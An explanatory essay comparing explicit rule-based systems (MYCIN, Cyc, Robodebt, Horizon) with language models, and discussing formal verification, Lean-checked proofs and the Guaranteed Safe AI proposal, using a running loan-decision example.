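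MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. With the lender's three hand-written rules, the goal would be to determine whether to refuse Ben. The engine searches for rules that conclude "refuse" and finds the one about debt payments above 40% of income. To apply it, the engine must divide Ben's debt payments by his income. It prompts for the two amounts, receives 1,344 and 3,200 euros, calculates 42%, and concludes "refuse".

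Because the engine keeps track of the rules it is using, people can ask it "why" while it is waiting for information and "how" once it has reached a conclusion. If the program prompts Carla for how long she has had her job and she types "why", it displays the rule that refuses applicants with less than six months in their job. If Ben asks how the program reached its refusal, it displays the debt rule and his 42%. If he then asks how it got the 42%, it displays the two amounts used to calculate it. He can continue until he reaches facts that somebody typed in.

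These answers are faithful because they come from the steps that produced the result, so no separate method has to reconstruct them. But the trace shows only which rules were applied, not the reasons behind them. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, later discussed its rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule, but not that the drug stains growing teeth, because nobody had entered that fact. A doctor treating a child with a life-threatening infection needs the reason to decide whether to make an exception.

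In a 1979 study, eight outside specialists assessed treatments that MYCIN and five Stanford specialists had proposed for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing who had proposed which. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the Stanford specialists. Even so, hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use.

### Cyc and the case for explicit knowledge

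The obvious remedy for missing reasons is to write down more knowledge. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, has taken this further than any other project. Its staff have entered tens of millions of common-sense statements by hand, such as that a horse has one head throughout its life.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI needs. The first is explanation. Someone who keeps asking "why" should eventually reach basic facts, and each fact or rule along the way should have a recorded source. Cyc produces such a trace for every argument it makes.

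In one example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. The program has rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. To prove that the person is smiling, the program assumes that they aren't and combines this assumption with the rules until it reaches a contradiction.

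The logic is valid, but each rule is only usually true, so the result is a strong argument, not a proof. Arguments that use more rules are less reliable. If ten rules each hold 95% of the time and their exceptions are independent, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. A complete trace of the reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true.

Lenat and Marcus also acknowledge a trade-off between how much a logic can express and how quickly a computer can reason with it. The lender's rules need only comparisons and words like "and" and "or", which a computer handles quickly. But ordinary language includes sentences such as "the broker hopes that the bank believes that the applicant plans to sell her house". Representing these requires a logic that allows statements about other statements, and a general method for drawing conclusions in such a logic is extremely slow. Most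 builders of rule systems therefore choose a simpler logic and give up some of the meaning.

Cyc stores its knowledge in the expressive logic but also keeps copies in other forms, which more than 1,100 specialised programs use for reasoning. One of them works out chains of locations in advance, so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of proving it link by link. Lenat reports in a footnote that the general reasoning program, meant as a last resort, ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team switched it off about ten years before the paper. Cyc is therefore fast on questions for which someone has built a shortcut. This is a respectable engineering solution, but it doesn't remove the conflict between expressiveness and speed. The paper argues from Cyc's design and from examples, so it gives little idea of how often Cyc's conclusions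 are right.

### What remains of the complaints about language models

The other half of Lenat and Marcus's argument is a list of failures from 2023. ChatGPT had invented a journal article when a doctor asked for a source, and lawyers had cited six nonexistent court cases in a filing. In answer to the pair's own questions, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of Romeo and Juliet, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Lenat and Marcus also cited a study in which a model's ability to recognise prime numbers changed sharply within months. They concluded that language models were weak in knowledge and in reasoning over several steps.

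The complaint about reasoning no longer describes current models, because a language model has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The prime-number result was questionable even in 2023. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that the test contained only primes, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" seemed to lose an ability it never had.

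Other complaints still apply. Suppliers change their models' behaviour with updates, and courts were still sanctioning lawyers for invented citations in 2025. The complaint about sources remains the most valid. A model can search the web and cite a page, which lets the reader check a claim, but it usually can't trace an answer to the training documents behind it, and its written reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer.

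Lenat and Marcus are right that explicit systems can do this better, but that isn't enough to make a system trustworthy, because its rules may be wrong or the organisation that runs it may refuse to admit a fault. Two government-owned services caused enormous harm in these ways without using any machine learning.

### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia introduced an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes it, the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported:

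assumed income per fortnight = annual income / 26

Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, lost her job, and then lived on benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The formula averages her earnings over the whole year, which comes to 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If her benefit was 600 dollars a fortnight and should fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200, the system calculates that she was entitled to only 200 dollars a fortnight. It bills her for 13 × 400 = 5,200 dollars, although she owes nothing.

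Anyone can follow this rule. The social security researcher Peter Whiteford told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that experts had long known many recipients' earnings vary. Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the figure was right. Now recipients had to disprove the figure, sometimes for work done five years earlier. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the official inquiry's finding that the pilot suggested 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

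The rule was also unlawful. Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, but the proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. By the end of 2016, critics had publicly identified the fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The scheme continued until late 2019. The government eventually repaid 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled 1.75 billion dollars of debt.

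Because the rule was simple, outsiders could work out what was wrong from the debts people received, which would have been much harder with an opaque predictor. But it took almost three more years to stop the scheme, because understanding the fault didn't give them the power to correct it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to get a review, and that departments explain the process in plain language and open their rules to independent experts.

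### Horizon

Britain's Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Independent operators ran most Post Office branches and had to repay any shortfall that Horizon reported. Software faults caused some of these shortfalls. In 2015, for example, an operator in the Scottish village of Dalmellington recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash, but the screen failed to close. She pressed the key several more times, so Horizon recorded the transfer four times and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

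The Post Office insisted that Horizon was accurate and prosecuted operators for theft and false accounting. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and an operator who couldn't see inside the system had little chance of finding any. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, and that some of these changes would look as if the operator had made them.

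Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, estimated in the first volume of its report in July 2025 that UK courts had convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon data. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Williams found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early system could make errors, while the organisation falsely maintained that the system's data was always accurate.

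The two systems failed the four requirements in different ways:

| Requirement | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Failed. The calculation was consistent, but the debts were often wrong. | Failed. Faults created shortfalls that didn't exist. |
| Traceability | Partly failed. Officials could repeat the calculation, but they concealed from the Ombudsman how the scheme had come about. | Failed. Operators couldn't get the full records, and some remote changes looked like their own. |
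| Explainability | Failed. People received an income figure to disprove, without an adequate account of how it led to a debt. | Failed. Operators saw a shortfall but not its cause. |
| Accessibility | Failed. The process relied on people going online, including those with little access to technology. | Not a main finding. |

Horizon was explicit, but it was opaque to the people accused on the basis of its output, partly because it was so large and partly because they couldn't see its code or its list of known errors. People can scrutinize a written rule only if they can see it. We can't infer from either case whether explicit systems fail more or less often than learned ones, since both became famous because they failed.

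### The cost of writing rules

Even an honest organisation may struggle to write the rules and keep them up to date. Lenat and Marcus estimate the work on Cyc's knowledge base at 2,000 person-years. Cyc's staff read sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked what a reader must know to see that the wet head belongs to the horse. They then made each fact as general as they could. Under one rule, Cyc assumes that two groups of living things don't overlap unless the biological classification puts one inside the other. For 10,000 kinds of animal and plant, this rule replaces about 100 million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse".

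Maintaining a system's rules can take as much work as writing them. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to choose compatible parts for its customers' orders. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed each year as the products changed.

Interactions between rules become harder to check as conditions are added. An assessor can check all eight combinations of the lender's three conditions, but 30 yes-or-no conditions produce more than a billion combinations. Software can often search these for contradictions, but someone still has to decide which rule should take precedence.

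Rules are also brittle, meaning they can fail badly just outside the situations considered by the people who wrote them. Suppose a freelance translator with ten years of steady income applies for a loan. She has no employer, so she leaves the field for time in her job empty. If the program treats that as zero months, it refuses her, and its trace correctly shows that zero is less than six. A loan officer would notice that the rule doesn't fit her case. A model trained on past loans can misjudge her too, but it may have learned that people like her usually repay.

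### The model proposes and a program checks

Lenat and Marcus suggest combining the two approaches so that logic and language models check each other. In the most successful version so far, an opaque model searches for an answer and an explicit program checks it. This works well when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, it takes some effort to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check 89 and 97 by multiplying them, whether they were found by a clever method or a guess.

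The lender's agent could read Carla's documents and report three facts, each with the line it came from. A short program would then check that the quoted lines are in the documents, that the points match the table and add up, and that the total leads to the stated decision. If any check failed, the file would go to a loan officer. The program can't determine whether the line "start date 1 March" refers to Carla's current job or her previous one, so a person would still have to check that.

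Mathematics provides a more impressive example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that each line follows from definitions, earlier results or axioms by fixed rules of logic. This check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

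The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day because the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof in case the original code was malicious.

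Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the main theorems rely on and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, written with Claude. It proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

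The proof is therefore reliable, and its logic is traceable down to the axioms. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks. The proof is much less explainable. Someone who read ten lines a minute would need about 14 years of full-time work to read the first version and about three weeks to read the short one, and could still finish without understanding why the argument works. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for mathematicians with the help of AI. The draft of 22 November had 265 pages and still rested on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove.

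This division may be acceptable for a proof, because mathematicians can use the theorem while they work on understanding it. Ana can't use a refusal in that way, and a checker that confirmed the refusal through a million correct steps would not give her a reason she could contest.

### The part the checker can't check

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Someone translating it hastily into Lean might write "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

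Lean would never accept a proof of that version, so its author would notice the mistake. Translation errors are more dangerous when they turn a hard statement into an easy one, because the proof then succeeds. Formal statements can also leave out part of a claim. Xena examined a collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 of which came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

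The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, because experts had already vetted a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked all of them carefully. Widely used collections also contain errors. In 2025 Azim Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary wording of more than half of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test for proof-writing AI.

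Lending policies are less precise than mathematics, so programmers can misinterpret them. Suppose a lender's handbook says that debt payments must not exceed 40% of income, meaning income after tax, but a programmer takes it to mean income before tax. Ben earns 3,200 euros after tax and perhaps 4,400 before. His payments are 42% of his after-tax income but 31% of his pre-tax income. A checker built on the programmer's reading would approve every loan like Ben's with a valid proof, even though the policy forbids it.

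### Language models that write rules

Writing formal statements and proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Language models can similarly reduce the work of writing ordinary rules and programs.

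The lender can instead ask a language model once to turn its lending policy into a program, have staff review it, and then run only that program on applications. The model may produce different code each time, but this variation occurs before the review and no longer affects Ana. The staff read perhaps 50 lines of code instead of 100,000 individual decisions a year, and each refusal has a trace.

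FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, used a similar method for research. A language model wrote short programs, and an explicit program scored their results. One task was to choose as many points as possible in an eight-dimensional grid so that no three lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. It produced a program that builds the set, not just a list of points, so the researchers could read how the set was built, and they noticed symmetries they hadn't known about.

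A reviewer can still miss a mistake, and generated code can be too long to read. Models also tend to build only what the request specifies. The coding agents in the study by Huq and colleagues wrote websites that worked but shut out many disabled people, because nobody had mentioned accessibility. A model that turns a lending policy into code may also leave out an exception that every loan officer knows but nobody has written down. Before using the program, the lender should run it on old applications and examine each case where the result differs from its staff's decision.

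### Checking answers against a written policy

Some companies already sell programs that check language models' answers. Amazon Web Services has offered one, called Automated Reasoning checks, to all customers since August 2025. A language model first translates a company's policy document into logical rules, which staff can inspect and correct. When a chatbot then gives an answer, a language model translates it into the same logical form, and a conventional program works out whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither.

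Amazon advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99%. In a late 2025 paper, its researchers reported more than 99% soundness for a related method, meaning it almost never passed an invalid statement as valid. The method achieves this by translating the same statement several times and comparing the results. This catches random errors, but a model may misinterpret an ambiguous policy the same way every time.

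A checker can also be sound because it approves very little. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 letters, of which 500 misstate the lending policy. The checker wrongly passes 1% of these, or 5 letters, and confirms 60% of the correct ones, or 5,700. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the approved letters is wrong, but loan officers have to read the other 4,295, most of which are correct. A lender that compares products should therefore ask what share of incorrect letters each checker passes and what share of correct ones it confirms, both measured on the lender's own policy.

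The checker compares the letter with the policy but does not check the facts. If the agent records that Ana missed a payment she made on time, the refusal still follows from the rules, and the letter passes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in 2024 to extend this approach to powerful AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they argue that testing can't rule out failures in situations nobody has tried. Their design has three parts:

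| Part | What it does | Version for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world | How loans, incomes and the economy lead to repayment or default |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Fewer than 6% of approved borrowers default |
| Verifier | Produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model | A proof that the approval policy keeps defaults below 6% in the model |

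The AI itself can remain opaque. The paper ranks versions of each part from weak to strong. A weak world model might be a learned model that nobody can read, and a weak verifier might only run tests. The strongest versions use a world model that people can inspect and a verifier that produces a complete proof. Because the future is uncertain, the guarantee will often be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

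That limit is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of a serious accident is at most 1 in 10,000, but the world model has a 2% chance of omitting something important. If the omission could make an accident certain, the overall risk may be just over 2%, about 200 times the proven limit.

Critics consider this the decisive weakness. Andrew Dickson argued in August 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough for the threats that matter most. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on human bodies, which biologists are far from being able to do. Data about the starting conditions would often be missing as well.

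Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything if it uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, just as engineers design a bridge for more weight than they expect it to carry. This is a good answer for narrow systems with well-understood physics, such as a controller for part of an electricity grid. It is weak for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers what those people might do with its advice.

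The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas that Dalrymple designed. The greatest visible progress has come from outside the programme. At least where the statement to be proved is exact, the formal proofs of 2026 have largely answered an objection that was reasonable in 2024, that proofs about large systems would take far too much expert work.

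Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the other two parts, the world model and the precise statement of what to prove. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem required no world model, and mathematicians had made its statement precise over centuries. The lender would need a correct model of next year's economy to prove that fewer than 6% of its approved borrowers will default.
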